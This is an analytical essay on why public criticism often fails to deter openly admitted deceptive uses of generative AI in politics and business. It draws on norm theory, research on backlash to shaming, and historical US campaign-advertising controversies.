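# When Public Criticism Fails to Stop Open Misuse of Generative AI

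## What open misuse is, and why criticism is expected to stop it

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. Synthetic media is content in any of these forms that people make or alter with generative AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. A cheapfake is misleading media made without AI, through ordinary editing such as slowing a recording, cropping a photograph or splicing two clips together.

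Open misuse is deceptive or abusive use of generative AI that the actor admits and defends. People who use these tools to deceive usually hide it, but since 2024 political committees, government offices, companies and researchers have released or permitted deceptive AI-made material and responded to criticism by saying they had done nothing wrong. "Abusive" covers material that harms the person it depicts even when it fools nobody, such as a sexualised image of a real woman who never posed for it. "Misuse" is the critics' word. The people who do it describe it as parody, free expression or ordinary persuasion with a new tool, and some of them have a reasonable defence.

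Critics generally expect exposure to stop open misuse. A norm is a shared expectation about how people in a given role should behave, and anyone who breaks one risks losing approval, votes, customers or standing. On this view, a politician whom the press catches using a forged clip will withdraw it, apologise and not do it again. This often happens. But critics who expect it are assuming that the actor has something to lose, and that the people whose opinion the actor values share the norm.

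### Deception, satire and labels

Unlike covert deception, open misuse does not depend on concealment. Passing off a cloned voice as a genuine recording fails once the audience finds out. Open misuse can continue after exposure, because the actor either never hid the method or does not mind who knows about it.

Satire is harder to separate from open misuse. A satirist wants the audience to recognise the exaggeration, and the joke fails if people take it as fact. A workable test is whether the piece would still achieve its purpose with a viewer who knew exactly which parts the maker had invented. A clip of a president wrestling a dragon passes easily. A convincing imitation of a candidate's voice, making a confession in a tone the candidate might really use, may pass with followers who know the account but fail with strangers who see a copy two days later. The word "parody" describes the maker's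 intention, but the audience changes each time somebody reposts the file.

Plainly labelled illustration is furthest from misuse. An advertisement about flood defences might show a street under water, with a clear notice that the image is AI-made. Such an advertisement attributes no act to any real person.

A disclosure label, a notice that a piece of media was made with AI, does not by itself turn a deepfake into an illustration. The label may be too small or too brief to notice, and it disappears when someone crops the picture or films the screen. Viewers who do read it learn how the clip was made, but not which of its contents are true. An "AI-generated" label on footage of a senator does not tell them whether the senator spoke the words, wrote them, or never said anything of the kind. The Senate Republicans' campaign committee made use of this ambiguity in 2025 with a video in which a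 likeness of Senator Chuck Schumer speaks words that he had given to a reporter but never said on camera. An image can also affect the feelings of a viewer who believes none of it.

Much political synthetic media seems to work through feeling of this sort. In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) classified 70 items from the 2024 American presidential election by whether they look realistic and whether they flatter or attack their subject. The sample came from the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which researchers at Purdue University maintain. Realistic attacks, which they call "darkfakes", made up 11.6 per cent, or about eight items, and realistic flattery made up 10.1 per cent. The other 78.3 per cent were visibly unreal, with heroic fantasies about a favoured politician making up 43.5 per cent of the sample and grotesque ones about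 an opponent 34.8 per cent. Several of the heroic items showed P'Nut, a squirrel with an Instagram following whom animal control had put down, rallying people to Donald Trump, and they did not depend on anyone believing that the squirrel had endorsed him. Wack and colleagues concluded that most political deepfakes do not aim to mislead. They also found that darkfakes were no more likely to be made with newer tools than with traditional editing.

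The way the database was compiled limits what the eight items can show. Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*, started from English-language news reports and social media posts, mostly about the United States, and followed links from them. A forgery that nobody discovered could not be included. At its launch, the database also left out audio-only material, including faked phone calls. Coders had to infer the purpose of each item, which Walker and colleagues acknowledge involves subjective judgement. The finding is good evidence that most of the deepfakes people talk about are not forgeries, but weak evidence about how many forgeries exist.

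The type of deepfake also matters when choosing remedies. Wack and colleagues warn that a blanket campaign against deepfakes would treat satire like a malicious attack from abroad, and defenders of AI-made political material make much the same complaint. Officials and campaigns now publish every type under their own names. Wack and colleagues cite White House pictures of Trump as a Jedi and as Superman, and realistic clips from Andrew Cuomo's team in the New York mayoral race, some of which smeared his opponent Zohran Mamdani. The smears raise a question of deception that the Jedi picture does not. Whether a smear becomes open misuse depends on how its publisher responds to criticism.

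### Three sanctions and a decision rule

Critics can use three kinds of pressure. A reputational sanction is a loss of approval, votes, business or standing caused by public criticism. Platform enforcement means that the service carrying the material labels it, limits its spread, removes it or suspends the account. Legal liability is exposure to fines, damages, court orders or criminal penalties.

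The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Social Norms and Social Roles* (1996), offered a general account of how such pressures enter a decision. A choice depends, he argued, on the intrinsic value of the option, on the "reputational benefit or cost" of taking it, and on what it does to a person's idea of himself. Norms therefore act like taxes on some behaviour and subsidies to other behaviour. With the two institutional penalties added, and self-image left aside for the moment, an actor goes ahead when

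G > R + (p × P) + (q × L)

G is what the actor expects to gain, in money, votes or attention. R is the damage to the actor's reputation. P is the loss from platform enforcement, and p is the probability of enforcement. L is the loss from legal liability, and q is the probability of liability.

Suppose a campaign is considering an advertisement with a fabricated clip of its opponent. All the numbers here are invented. The campaign expects the advertisement to bring in the equivalent of $100,000 and criticism to cost it $30,000 in lost support. Removal by the platform would cost $40,000 and has a one-in-four chance of happening, for an expected cost of $10,000. A court might also impose a $200,000 fine, with a one-in-ten chance, for an expected cost of $20,000. The expected costs total $60,000, which is less than the benefit, so the campaign runs the advertisement. In some rows of the table,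 the fine arrives only after the election, when the campaign values a dollar half as much as it does now. In others, the criticism draws so much attention and so many sympathetic donations that it leaves the campaign $20,000 better off.

| Invented case (thousands of dollars, gain = 100) | Reputational cost | Expected platform cost | Expected legal cost | Total | Chance of a fine that would deter |
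|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism hurts, fine comes before the vote | 30 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 30% |
| Criticism hurts, fine comes after the vote | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 60% |
| Criticism helps, fine comes before the vote | −20 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 55% |
| Criticism helps, fine comes after the vote | −20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | none |

In the last row, even a guaranteed fine would not be enough, because it would raise the total only to 90. Platform enforcement is little better in this example, since guaranteed removal in the first row also raises the total to 90.

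A secret forger pays only if caught. Suppose the same campaign hid its part in the clip and had a 40 per cent chance of being caught. Exposure would then cost it far more in reputation, say $120,000, because it would have lied about the clip as well as made it. With the same platform and legal costs, the expected total is 0.4 × ($120,000 + $10,000 + $20,000) = $60,000, the same as if it had admitted making the clip. By admitting it, the campaign gives up the chance of paying nothing but avoids the added damage to its reputation from being caught in a lie.

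Admission also changes which countermeasures are useful. Much of the work on deepfakes goes into detecting them, but detection does nothing about an actor who admits making them. Once discovery is certain, the remaining questions are how severe the penalty is, how soon it comes and whether anyone will impose it. Writers on crime have ranked penalties by these three factors since Cesare Beccaria in the eighteenth century.

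The reputational term, R, is unusual because it isn't necessarily a penalty. Sunstein observed that some people like the disapproval that comes with breaking a rule, and that those who flout a general norm may conform closely to the norms of their own circle. For a campaign, that circle is its voters and donors, and survey experiments on AI in campaigns try to measure the sign and size of R.

### How norms form, spread and weaken

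If criticism works through reputation, its effect depends on what damages a reputation. Sunstein's explanation starts with how other people behave. He cites an experiment in which the psychologist Robert Cialdini put flyers under the windscreen wipers of parked cars. Over a third of drivers threw the flyer on the ground, but almost none did among those who noticed the flyer and had just seen a stranger pick up a discarded bag and put it in a bin.

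People often say in public what they do not think in private because they take their cue from one another, so a norm may have far less support than it seems to have. Sunstein called people who set out to change norms "norm entrepreneurs", and they exploit this hidden disagreement. Once a few people openly reject a norm, it becomes easier for others to do the same, and more join in. He called this process a "norm bandwagon". At some point, disapproval falls on those who still follow the old norm instead. A "norm cascade" is a rapid shift of a whole society towards new norms, and he gave the attack on apartheid and the fall of Communism as examples.

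Persuasion depends partly on who is doing it. Sunstein thought Nancy Reagan's advice to teenagers to "just say no" to drugs might well make "yes" more attractive. He contrasted it with a private campaign against smoking among African Americans. Its posters in the Harlem subway showed a skeletal Marlboro man lighting a cigarette for a black child, with a caption about an industry that once made black people pick tobacco and now wanted them to smoke it. Smoking among black teenagers had fallen to about a quarter of its level a decade earlier, while the rate among white teenagers had hardly changed. Sunstein cautiously credited the campaign with only part of that difference.

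*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and describes a life cycle in three stages. During emergence, norm entrepreneurs persuade a critical mass of states to adopt the standard. During the cascade, other states follow because they want legitimacy and esteem and feel pressure to conform. During internalisation, the norm becomes so obvious that nobody argues about it. The paper tentatively places the tipping point between emergence and cascade at about a third of all states. About twenty countries adopted women's suffrage between 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more did so in the following twenty years. A ban on anti-personnel land mines had the support of 60 states in May 1997 and 124 by that December, although the United States did not join.

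Finnemore and Sikkink stress that many norms never reach a tipping point. One sign that a norm has at least taken hold is that people who break it feel obliged to explain themselves. American officials gave reasons for keeping landmines in Korea, which suggests they thought the decision needed justifying. The same applies to open misuse. A campaign that answers criticism with "it was labelled" or "it was satire" accepts that an unlabelled, serious forgery would have been wrong, while one that responds by posting another clip makes no such concession.

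Finnemore and Sikkink also account for people who break rules for a cause. Suffragettes, for example, smashed windows and refused to pay taxes because they disputed the standards of proper conduct. People who promote a norm always think it is a good one, so a maker of AI parody who thinks disclosure rules stifle political speech can also claim to be a norm entrepreneur.

Defenders of open misuse are often defending an existing practice against a proposed norm. In a 2016 article on resistance to normative change, Alan Bloomfield called people who do this "antipreneurs". Their position has advantages because they don't have to persuade anyone to do anything new, and delaying the norm serves them as well as defeating it. A consultant who says that political advertisements have always exaggerated, and that AI is one more editing tool, is acting as an antipreneur.

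Norms that seemed settled can also break down. Ryder McKeown called this "norm regress" in a 2009 study of the American debate about torture after the attacks of September 2001. McKeown argued that officials reinterpreted a prohibition hardly anyone had questioned and defended the reinterpretation in public, which turned the prohibition into a matter of opinion. A single clip can involve both a new norm that fails to spread and an old one that weakens. The duty to label synthetic media is new and may never gain wide acceptance. The rule against putting invented words in an opponent's mouth is much older, and an actor who openly breaks it and prospers may weaken it.

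### How one public event can loosen a norm

An experiment by three economists shows how quickly such loosening can happen. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, start from a model of a person choosing between an act that fits a controversial view and one that does not. In simplified form the person's payoff is

U = V + h × [s × a + (1 − s) × b]

V is the satisfaction of acting on one's own view, and is zero for the opposite choice. The weight h is how much the person cares what the audience thinks, and is zero in private. The person expects a share s of the audience to sympathise with the controversial view. The chance that a sympathiser will take the person for one of their own is a, and the chance that an opponent will do the same is b. News that the view is popular raises s, which makes the act more attractive in public but does not change its appeal in private.

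To test this, the researchers recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh metropolitan area between August and October 2018. In 2016, Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area and Hillary Clinton had won the county that contains the city, so the researchers could truthfully tell half the participants that Trump had won locally and the other half that Clinton had. Participants then read a quotation in which the founder of the Federation for American Immigration Reform called for a lasting European-American majority, and each could earn an extra dollar by authorising a donation to the organisation. Half learned that the results would appear online only as percentages, while the other half read a text implying that their own decision might appear next to their name.

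Among those who had heard that Clinton won, 30 per cent authorised the donation in private and 20 per cent in public. Among those who had heard that Trump won, 31 per cent did so in private and 33 per cent in public. The private rates were nearly equal, so opinions had not changed, but the social penalty for acting on them in public had disappeared. On average, the Clinton group estimated that 42.6 per cent of local voters shared the founder's view, and the Trump group estimated 50.1 per cent.

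A second experiment looked at the people who do the judging. In November 2018 the team asked 1,830 self-described Democrats to split two dollars between themselves and an earlier participant who had authorised the donation. The Democrats gave $0.88 on average when the donor had acted publicly in an area that Trump had won, and $0.78 to $0.81 in the other three conditions. This difference is small, and the comparison with public donors in areas Clinton had won is only borderline significant (p = 0.051). The evidence is much stronger for the share who gave nothing, which was 8 per cent for public donors in Trump areas and 18 to 22 per cent in the other conditions. Bursztyn and colleagues explain the leniency by arguing that where a view is popular, observers can infer that someone who acts on it may only be going along with the neighbours.

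These results both support and undercut the critics' expectation. Where people thought the view was unpopular, making donations visible cut them by a third, a reputational sanction that worked without anyone voicing criticism. One sentence about an election was enough to remove that effect. Bursztyn and colleagues urge caution in applying this to real elections, and note that their main design cannot distinguish a Trump effect from a Clinton effect, though a smaller experiment around the November 2016 vote pointed to Trump. Sunstein, quoted in Chicago magazine on an early version of the work, found it suggestive but no proof that norms against incivility and hatred were eroding. Giving a dollar to an anti-immigration group also has little to do with forgery. Still, the mechanism requires only a public event that changes what people think others tolerate. A fabricated clip from a prominent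 office that draws loud criticism but no penalty could be such an event.

### Why condemnation can reward the person condemned

In the cases so far, criticism has at worst failed to damage a reputation, but research on human rights describes cases in which it brings a reputational benefit. Activists and governments have long relied on "naming and shaming", the public denunciation of a state that mistreats its people. *Backlash* (2016), by the political scientist Rochelle Terman, tries to explain why this sometimes makes matters worse. Its central idea is defiance, a term Lawrence Sherman had used in criminology for punishment that provokes further offending. A defiant state commits itself more deeply to a practice in a proud, unashamed reaction against its critics.

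Terman distinguishes defiance from resistance. A government that resists wants to keep a practice for its own reasons, and enough pressure will wear it down. A defiant government may have cared little about the practice until outsiders attacked it, and more pressure strengthens its commitment. Terman names three conditions that make defiance more likely: weak ties between critic and target, a critic who seems biased or inaccurate, and criticism that degrades the target instead of condemning the act.

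Condemnation then strengthens politicians at home who already opposed the norm, and makes compliance look like surrender for those who might have gone along with it. Local activists for the norm begin to look like agents of a foreign power. Terman's main illustration is a Ugandan bill against homosexuality, some versions of which carried the death penalty. Western governments condemned it, and President Obama warned that it would complicate relations. President Museveni, who seems to have preferred a milder outcome, urged members of parliament to consider foreign policy, but they passed the bill unanimously, and he signed it in front of the international press. A court later struck it down because too few members had been present for the vote, which spared Museveni from seeming to give in. Even John Nagenda, a presidential adviser who had opposed the bill early on, complained of a colonial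 tone in the threats to withdraw aid.

In *State shaming often ineffective*, an interview published by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, Terman suggested that Vladimir Putin had probably gained popularity at home from Western outrage over Russia's law against "gay propaganda", and that a leader who foresees such a reaction may provoke it on purpose. Under the decision rule, the criticism then becomes a gain instead of a loss, so the actor wants more of it.

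Criticism can still work, but its effect depends partly on who makes it. In an essay for Public Seminar, Terman summarised later work, based on cross-national data, survey experiments and a case study of Iran, which found that criticism from friends and allies is more credible and works better, while criticism from rivals often backfires. Allies, however, are reluctant to criticise because they risk losing the relationship. Rivals criticise often, partly because condemning an opponent pleases their own supporters and damages the opponent's standing whether or not anything changes. Shaming is therefore most common where it is least likely to work. Similarly, when a fabricated video draws thousands of angry posts from the opposing party, those posts may be better evidence of that party's incentives than of pressure on the publisher.

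Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, reached a similar view from the psychology of emotion. He uses "shaming" only for emotionally charged criticism that attacks something central to a person's identity, not for factual reporting, legal complaints or recommendations. Shame, unlike guilt, concerns a defect in the person rather than an act. When outsiders shame a group, its members may hear contempt for all of them, and established leaders can turn that resentment into a lasting movement. He argues that criticism is least likely to backfire when it addresses a specific act that the target can change, comes from inside the group, leaves popular attitudes alone, and also puts pressure on the people who help the offender.

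His article is mainly an argument from theory, and he calls the evidence on outcomes mixed. Studies find that shaming improves conduct in some circumstances, for instance where domestic opposition to the abuse is already strong or where the state has signed a treaty against it. In these places, some local people already regard the norm as their own. Terman similarly told CISAC that shaming fails where the target does not accept that the conduct is wrong.

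### From states to campaigns and companies

Research on states does not transfer neatly to a party committee or a software firm. Terman answers one version of this problem, the objection that states have no feelings to hurt, by arguing that the underlying psychology concerns groups and that nations are especially strong groups. Political parties plausibly qualify as well. Terman's examples in the *Public Seminar* essay include a Trump supporter who boasts to fellow Republicans that a restaurant threw him out over his hat, and a liberal who proudly circulates an insult from a far-right activist. These examples illustrate the psychology but are not evidence about campaigns.

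Public criticism should harm a company more than a government, unless the company's customers like its owner for being defiant. Customers and advertisers can switch to a competitor far more quickly than citizens can leave a country, and few of them feel insulted when a newspaper attacks the company. Political candidates fall somewhere between the two. Their core supporters may enjoy the outrage, but candidates usually also need the votes of some people who don't, and any penalty must come before the election to matter.

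The largest difference is the law. Finnemore and Sikkink were writing about states, which have no authority above them to punish them, so enforcement depends mostly on reputation. Campaigns and companies answer to courts. Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim argue in *Lawmakers as Norm Entrepreneurs* that law can also create social norms where none existed, though they add that legal intervention may have undesirable effects. However, the tipping point of one third has no obvious domestic counterpart. It is a rough estimate for states, which are easy to count, and nobody has settled who belongs to the corresponding population of campaigns, consultants and anonymous accounts.

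A collection of examples of open misuse will make criticism look weaker than it is, because it starts with actors whom criticism had already failed to stop. A campaign that dropped a fabricated clip because a lawyer, a donor or the candidate's own staff objected leaves no public trace. According to Terman, a quiet objection from a friend is the kind most likely to work, so public cases tend to leave out the most effective criticism.

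## Earlier norm breaches in American political advertising

American campaigns broke advertising norms long before generative AI existed. Four episodes between 1988 and 2019 drew loud objections at the time: a racial appeal, a false claim about welfare, a doctored photograph and a slowed video. The photograph and the video were cheapfakes, but most of the research concerns the other two episodes, specifically how voters react to racial appeals and how politicians react to fact-checks.

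### The Horton appeal, 1988

Willie Horton was a young black man serving a life sentence for murder in Massachusetts. He escaped while on a weekend pass and attacked a white couple in their home, stabbing the man and raping the woman. George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president in 1988, repeatedly told the story to discredit his opponent, the state's governor Michael Dukakis, but the best-known television advertisement about Horton came from a group with no formal tie to the campaign.

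That separation gave Bush's side an answer to critics. Lee Atwater, Bush's campaign manager, said at the time, "Our campaign made no TV commercials about Willie Horton." According to *Executing Hortons* (Mendelberg, 1997), he later confessed to approving the appeal and apologised for it, but maintained that it had nothing to do with race. This defence had some merit, as Time accepted, in an article otherwise hostile to the campaign, that the Republicans would have attacked the prison-leave policy if Horton had been white. The same article recalled a speech in which Atwater mentioned that the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson had visited Dukakis's home, and joked that Dukakis might put Horton on the ticket.

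*The Race Card* (Mendelberg, 2001) recounts that no politician or journalist publicly called the appeal racial for 19 of the campaign's 22 weeks, until Jackson did so on 21 October. Bush's campaign vehemently denied the charge, and most commentators who considered it sided with Bush. Even so, his poll ratings soon began to fall steeply, though too late to cost him the election.

Mendelberg argues that many white voters sincerely believe in racial equality but also resent black Americans' claims on public resources. An implicit appeal, which carries its racial content in pictures and avoids racial words, stirs that resentment without the viewer noticing. Once somebody names the racial content, the viewer recognises a breach of the norm and discounts both the message and their own reaction to it. Jackson therefore only had to point out that the appeal was racist, because voters already thought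 racism was wrong and wanted to think well of themselves.

A slide in one candidate's polls can have many causes, so Mendelberg also ran experiments. In the spring of 1992, 77 white students at the University of Michigan watched about ten minutes of old television news. At random, some saw a report on Horton and others saw one on pollution in Boston Harbor. A questionnaire weeks earlier had measured their racial prejudice, and Mendelberg had picked students from the top and bottom tenths of the scores. Leaving out the control variables, the model was

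opinion = a + b₁ × P + b₂ × H + b₃ × (P × H)

Opinion runs from 0 to 1, with 1 the strongest opposition to government action on racial inequality. P is 1 for the more prejudiced students and 0 for the others, and H is 1 for those who saw the Horton report. Among students who watched the pollution report, the more prejudiced scored b₁ = 0.25 higher than the others. Among those who watched the Horton report, the gap was b₁ + b₃ = 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40. The coefficient b₂ was close to zero, so the Horton report had little effect on the less prejudiced students. Mendelberg also tested whether the report made worry about crime a stronger influence on opinions about policing and punishment, as Bush's defenders would predict, and found no sign that it did.

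This experiment is evidence that a racial appeal works when no one points it out, at least on a small group of eighteen-year-olds. The claim that pointing it out weakens its effect rests on later experiments in the book, with 251 white residents of two Michigan cities and 228 in New Jersey.

Jackson's charge did not deter later campaigns, whatever its effect on Bush in October. Mendelberg describes advertisements that Republican candidates for governor in California, Illinois and Texas ran in 1994, with blurred black-and-white images of fictional armed rapists. Bill Keller of the Marshall Project, a news organisation that covers criminal justice, told The World that the Horton advertisement taught Democrats to be "tougher than tough" on crime. Coded appeals spread, but hardly anyone defended them as racial appeals, which suggests that the norm still had some influence.

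### When naming the appeal stopped hurting

Huber and Lapinski soon questioned the theory in *The "Race Card" Revisited* (2006), which reported two randomised experiments with more than 6,300 respondents. People tended to reject openly racial appeals, but implicit appeals were no better than explicit ones at making racial resentment influence their opinions. In *Racial Priming Revived* (2008), Mendelberg replied that this result conflicted with 17 experiments on more than 5,000 people. She also argued that Huber and Lapinski had asked about racial attitudes just before showing the advertisements, which would have made everyone think about race, and that many participants may never have seen the advertisement assigned to them. Huber and Lapinski answered that these concerns were unfounded and that the studies supporting her had serious design flaws.

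In *The Changing Norms of Racial Political Rhetoric and the End of Racial Priming*, Valentino, Neuner and Vandenbroek (2018) proposed that norms had shifted so that the difference between open and coded racial appeals no longer mattered much. In four nationally representative survey experiments, racial attitudes had a large and stable influence on political judgements whether the message was explicit or implicit. Many participants recognised the hostile content and were no longer angered or disturbed by it. Mendelberg had argued that voters pull back when they recognise a racial appeal, but if Valentino and his co-authors are right, recognition now changes very little.

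It is less clear when the norm against explicit racial appeals weakened. Valentino, Newburg and Neuner (2018) analysed presidential campaigns from 1984 onwards and found more racial rhetoric in 2016 than before, which would fit a recent norm regress. But Reny, Valenzuela and Collingwood (2020) tested anti-immigrant and anti-Latino appeals in two survey experiments, one before Donald Trump's rise and one after his victory, and Mendelberg's model failed in both. Together with Huber and Lapinski's results, this suggests that the penalty for explicit appeals was already weak before 2016, or had never been as strong as the Horton story implied.

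Most of these experiments also vary what the campaign says rather than what critics accuse it of. *The "Racist Card"*, a conference paper from August 2026, addresses accusations directly. It agrees that accusations of racist appeals are losing political power but disputes that decaying norms are the reason.

### A law that made candidates own their attacks

In 2002 Congress tried to discourage negative advertising through the "stand by your ad" provision of the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act, which requires federal candidates to say in their television and radio advertisements that they approve the message. The idea was that few politicians would want their own voice attached to a smear. In the decision rule, the law was meant to raise R, the reputational damage, without banning any content.

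The provision had a negligible effect on the tone of the 2004 campaign, the first presidential race it covered, and by 2012 advertising was extremely negative by historical standards. One reason is that independent groups make many of the attacks. The Dartmouth's *Study examines attack advertisement funding* (2012) reported on research by the political scientist Deborah Brooks and her co-author Michael Murov, who found that attacks by candidates and by independent groups persuade equally well, but that candidates face more backlash when they sponsor the attack themselves. A candidate therefore does better if an independent group attacks instead. Since 2010 that group has often been a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with a candidate.

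The spoken approval may even help the attack. Minah Jung and Clayton Critcher, in *How Encouraging Niceness Can Incentivize Nastiness* (2018), reported four studies in which people judged advertisements with and without it. The approval made attacks on an opponent's policies more believable but had no consistent effect on positive advertisements or attacks on character. In one of the studies, 338 participants read invented campaign advertisements, and the approval also improved their opinion of the attacking candidate, according to NYU Stern's *Professor Minah Jung's joint research on approval taglines*.

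Critcher told Pacific Standard that many people took the phrase as a sign that the advertisement "had been touched by regulation". According to a summary from NYU Stern, the boost was about as strong when the researchers repeatedly reminded participants that the Federal Election Commission had not evaluated the content. These results are ratings of advertisements, not votes. Still, Congress wrote the rule to embarrass attackers, and it seems to have given some of them official respectability.

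### The Romney campaign and the fact-checkers, 2012

In August 2012 the Republican candidate Mitt Romney ran advertisements accusing President Obama of gutting the work requirement for welfare. The administration had offered to let states try new ways of getting recipients to meet the requirement. Fact-checkers rejected the claim. According to Salon (2012), The Washington Post gave the advertisement four Pinocchios, PolitiFact rated it "pants on fire", and the Associated Press called it factually inaccurate.

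In CBS News's *Romney Pollster*, Romney's pollster, Neil Newhouse, said, "We're not going to let our campaign be dictated by fact checkers," adding that they brought their own "thoughts and beliefs" to the work. The report notes that a few weeks earlier Romney had said campaigns should withdraw advertisements that were not factually correct. His staff said the welfare advertisements were their most effective so far, according to HuffPost's *Mitt Romney Campaign* (2012). The Boston Globe's *Points Amiss in Romney's Ads on Welfare* (2012) found that the message was resonating with some swing-state voters.

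The remark became an embarrassment. HuffPost reported that Obama paraphrased it to a crowd in Virginia as "We will not let the truth get in the way". *You can handle the truth* (Brown, 2012) recalls that Bill Clinton scolded the campaign for it at the Democratic convention. The criticism did not change the campaign's behaviour. On 30 October, a week before the election, it repeated the welfare claim in a new advertisement, which the Los Angeles Times, in *A new Romney ad, a new misleading claim*, drily described as keeping a summer promise. Romney lost, but no evidence links his defeat to the claim.

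The attitude then spread to both parties. By 2014 the Kentucky Democrat Alison Grimes and the Republican Governors Association were both running advertisements with claims that journalists had already found false. A Democratic consultant told the American Press Institute, "We're not going to let fact-checkers write our ads anymore." Newhouse had meanwhile explained the reasoning, saying that a fact-check "doesn't mean a damn thing" unless an opponent puts it in a television advertisement.

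### Do warnings about fact-checks deter politicians?

Nyhan and Reifler (2014) argue in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, which appeared in a journal the following year, that politicians who publicly defy fact-checkers provide little evidence of how many others are deterred. They write that the proper comparison is between how often politicians mislead now and how often they would if nobody checked. They quote another Republican consultant, Rick Wilson, who complained of "less and less latitude for B.S. in ads".

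To test whether the threat of fact-checking deters false claims, researchers randomly divided 1,169 state legislators, in nine states where PolitiFact had a local partner, into three groups. Between August and October 2012, the first group received three letters warning that a bad rating could damage their reputation and their chances of re-election, with examples of "pants on fire" verdicts. The second group received letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements, and the third received no letters. The second group was included to test whether knowing they were being watched changed legislators' behaviour, and its results did not differ significantly from the third group's.

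Between the first letters and election day, PolitiFact or the press questioned the accuracy of 22 legislators in the two comparison groups (2.8 per cent) and five in the warned group (1.3 per cent). The warned legislators did not get less coverage overall, so they had not simply gone quiet. However, the result depends on only 27 people. It is significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.028), but the difference in PolitiFact ratings alone is not (p = 0.125). The legislators were also minor figures with little press coverage, so one bad story matters more to them than to a presidential candidate.

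Ma (2023), in *Fact-checking as a deterrent*, tried to repeat the finding with a similar warning, looking at legislators' Twitter posts around Trump's first impeachment trial. Ma found only limited evidence that the warning made the posts more accurate.

Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026) randomised fact-checks in *Fact-Checking Politicians*. They followed 55 middle-ranking Italian members of parliament for sixteen weeks in 2021. In each of ten weeks, Pagella Politica, Italy's main fact-checking organisation, checked one randomly chosen false statement by one randomly chosen member and tagged the member when it posted the verdict. Those members then made fewer false statements, a drop of more than a quarter of a standard deviation that lasted up to eight weeks.

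They partly replaced false claims with silence or with claims too vague to check, and did not make more true ones. Nyhan and Reifler had wondered whether the legislators they studied did something similar but could not measure it.

Politicians may have reason to care about fact-checks even if voters mostly don't. Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, ran eight experiments in the last two months of the 2020 campaign and found that fact-checks reliably corrected beliefs but had minuscule effects on attitudes. However, in three studies about abortion, Ausubel, Davies and Porter (2025), in *The Reputational Penalty*, found that fact-checks lowered opinions of the politicians who had spread the misinformation. Mattozzi and colleagues suspect that the damage from being caught grows with each repetition,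 and that party bosses and future employers notice even when voters do not.

### Two cheapfakes: Rubio's handshake and Pelosi's speech

On 18 February 2016, two days before the South Carolina primary, Marco Rubio's strategist Todd Harris gave reporters printouts from a website that Ted Cruz's campaign had paid for. The printouts included an image of Rubio shaking hands with Obama, which illustrated a page about a trade vote. Somebody had put Rubio's face on another man's body. "This is how phony and deceitful the Cruz campaign has become," Harris said (CNN, 2016).

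Cruz's spokesman, Rick Tyler, went through several defences in two days. The campaign first insisted that it would not use an inauthentic picture. About half an hour later, according to Mediaite's *Cruz Campaign Pushes Photoshopped Image of Rubio Shaking Hands with Obama* (2016), Tyler offered to "swap it out" if Rubio had a better one. The Hill's *Rubio campaign knocks Cruz over faked photo* (2016) noted that he also accused Rubio's side of using altered pictures of Cruz. The next day he told Fox News, "Every picture in a political campaign is Photoshopped." He added, correctly, that Rubio and Obama had shaken hands, which the Rubio campaign's press release *Hilarious* (2016) conceded in passing.

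The campaign then responded to the criticism by replacing the picture with a genuine one of the two men, a change it did not announce but Mediaite spotted. Tyler never accepted that altering the image was wrong. Cruz dismissed him a few days later over a different falsehood, the suggestion that Rubio had mocked the Bible, while insisting that everything else the campaign had said about its rivals was truthful (Miller, 2016). Cruz had presented himself as the candidate who did not go into the gutter, so his reputation was at stake, and the sanction came from inside his own campaign.

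On 22 May 2019 a Facebook page called Politics WatchDog posted a clip of Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic speaker of the House of Representatives, at a public event. PolitiFact (2019) and other news organisations showed that somebody had slowed the sound, which made her seem drunk or ill. The Washington Times (2019) counted more than 2.5 million views on Facebook within two days. The video was not an advertisement, and no campaign admitted to making it.

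Rudy Giuliani, Trump's personal lawyer, shared the video of Nancy Pelosi, asked what was wrong with her, and deleted his post minutes later. He told The Washington Post (2019) that he had removed it in case it was doctored, but also called it a "caricature" of an already halting speech pattern. Trump posted a different clip, a montage of Pelosi's stumbles at a news conference, which Poynter (2019) described as selectively edited.

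YouTube took the slowed video down and Twitter left copies up, as the Post reported in *Facebook acknowledges Pelosi video is faked but declines to delete it*. Facebook kept the video and told users that it was false. Pelosi said Facebook was knowingly "lying to the public", according to the Inquirer's *US Speaker Nancy Pelosi slams Facebook over deceptive video*. Facebook's head of product policy, Monika Bickert, defended the decision by saying that viewers received a warning, according to KSL TV's *Pelosi Slams Facebook For Not Removing Altered Video* (2019). Criticism got one prominent post deleted but had little effect on the video itself. Later that year, Facebook confirmed that it would not send politicians' advertisements to fact-checkers.

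### Which lessons carry over to AI-made media

Campaigns can defend AI-generated advertisements with almost the same arguments used for earlier ones. Tyler argued that the picture showed something that had happened, and that everyone alters pictures. Giuliani called the video a caricature, and Newhouse said the fact-checkers were biased. A campaign that has a deepfake speak a politician's printed words, as the Senate Republicans did with Schumer, is making Tyler's first argument, that the advertisement shows something real. Campaigns also still leave the worst material to outsiders, because the incentive Brooks and Murov found does not depend on how an advertisement is made.

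Mendelberg's mechanism applies poorly to open misuse of generative AI. If naming the racial appeal in the Horton ad worked, it was because viewers had not noticed the racial content and shared the norm against it. When someone openly posts a deepfake, critics have nothing hidden to reveal. The nearest parallel is the later finding by Valentino and his co-authors that people can see exactly what a message is meant to do and not mind.

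Earlier fakes could also be exposed by finding the original. Reporters settled the Cruz dispute in hours because they found the stock photograph used to make the fake, and the slowed Pelosi clip could be compared with the original recording. A wholly generated image has no original to compare it with, though that matters only when its maker denies the forgery.

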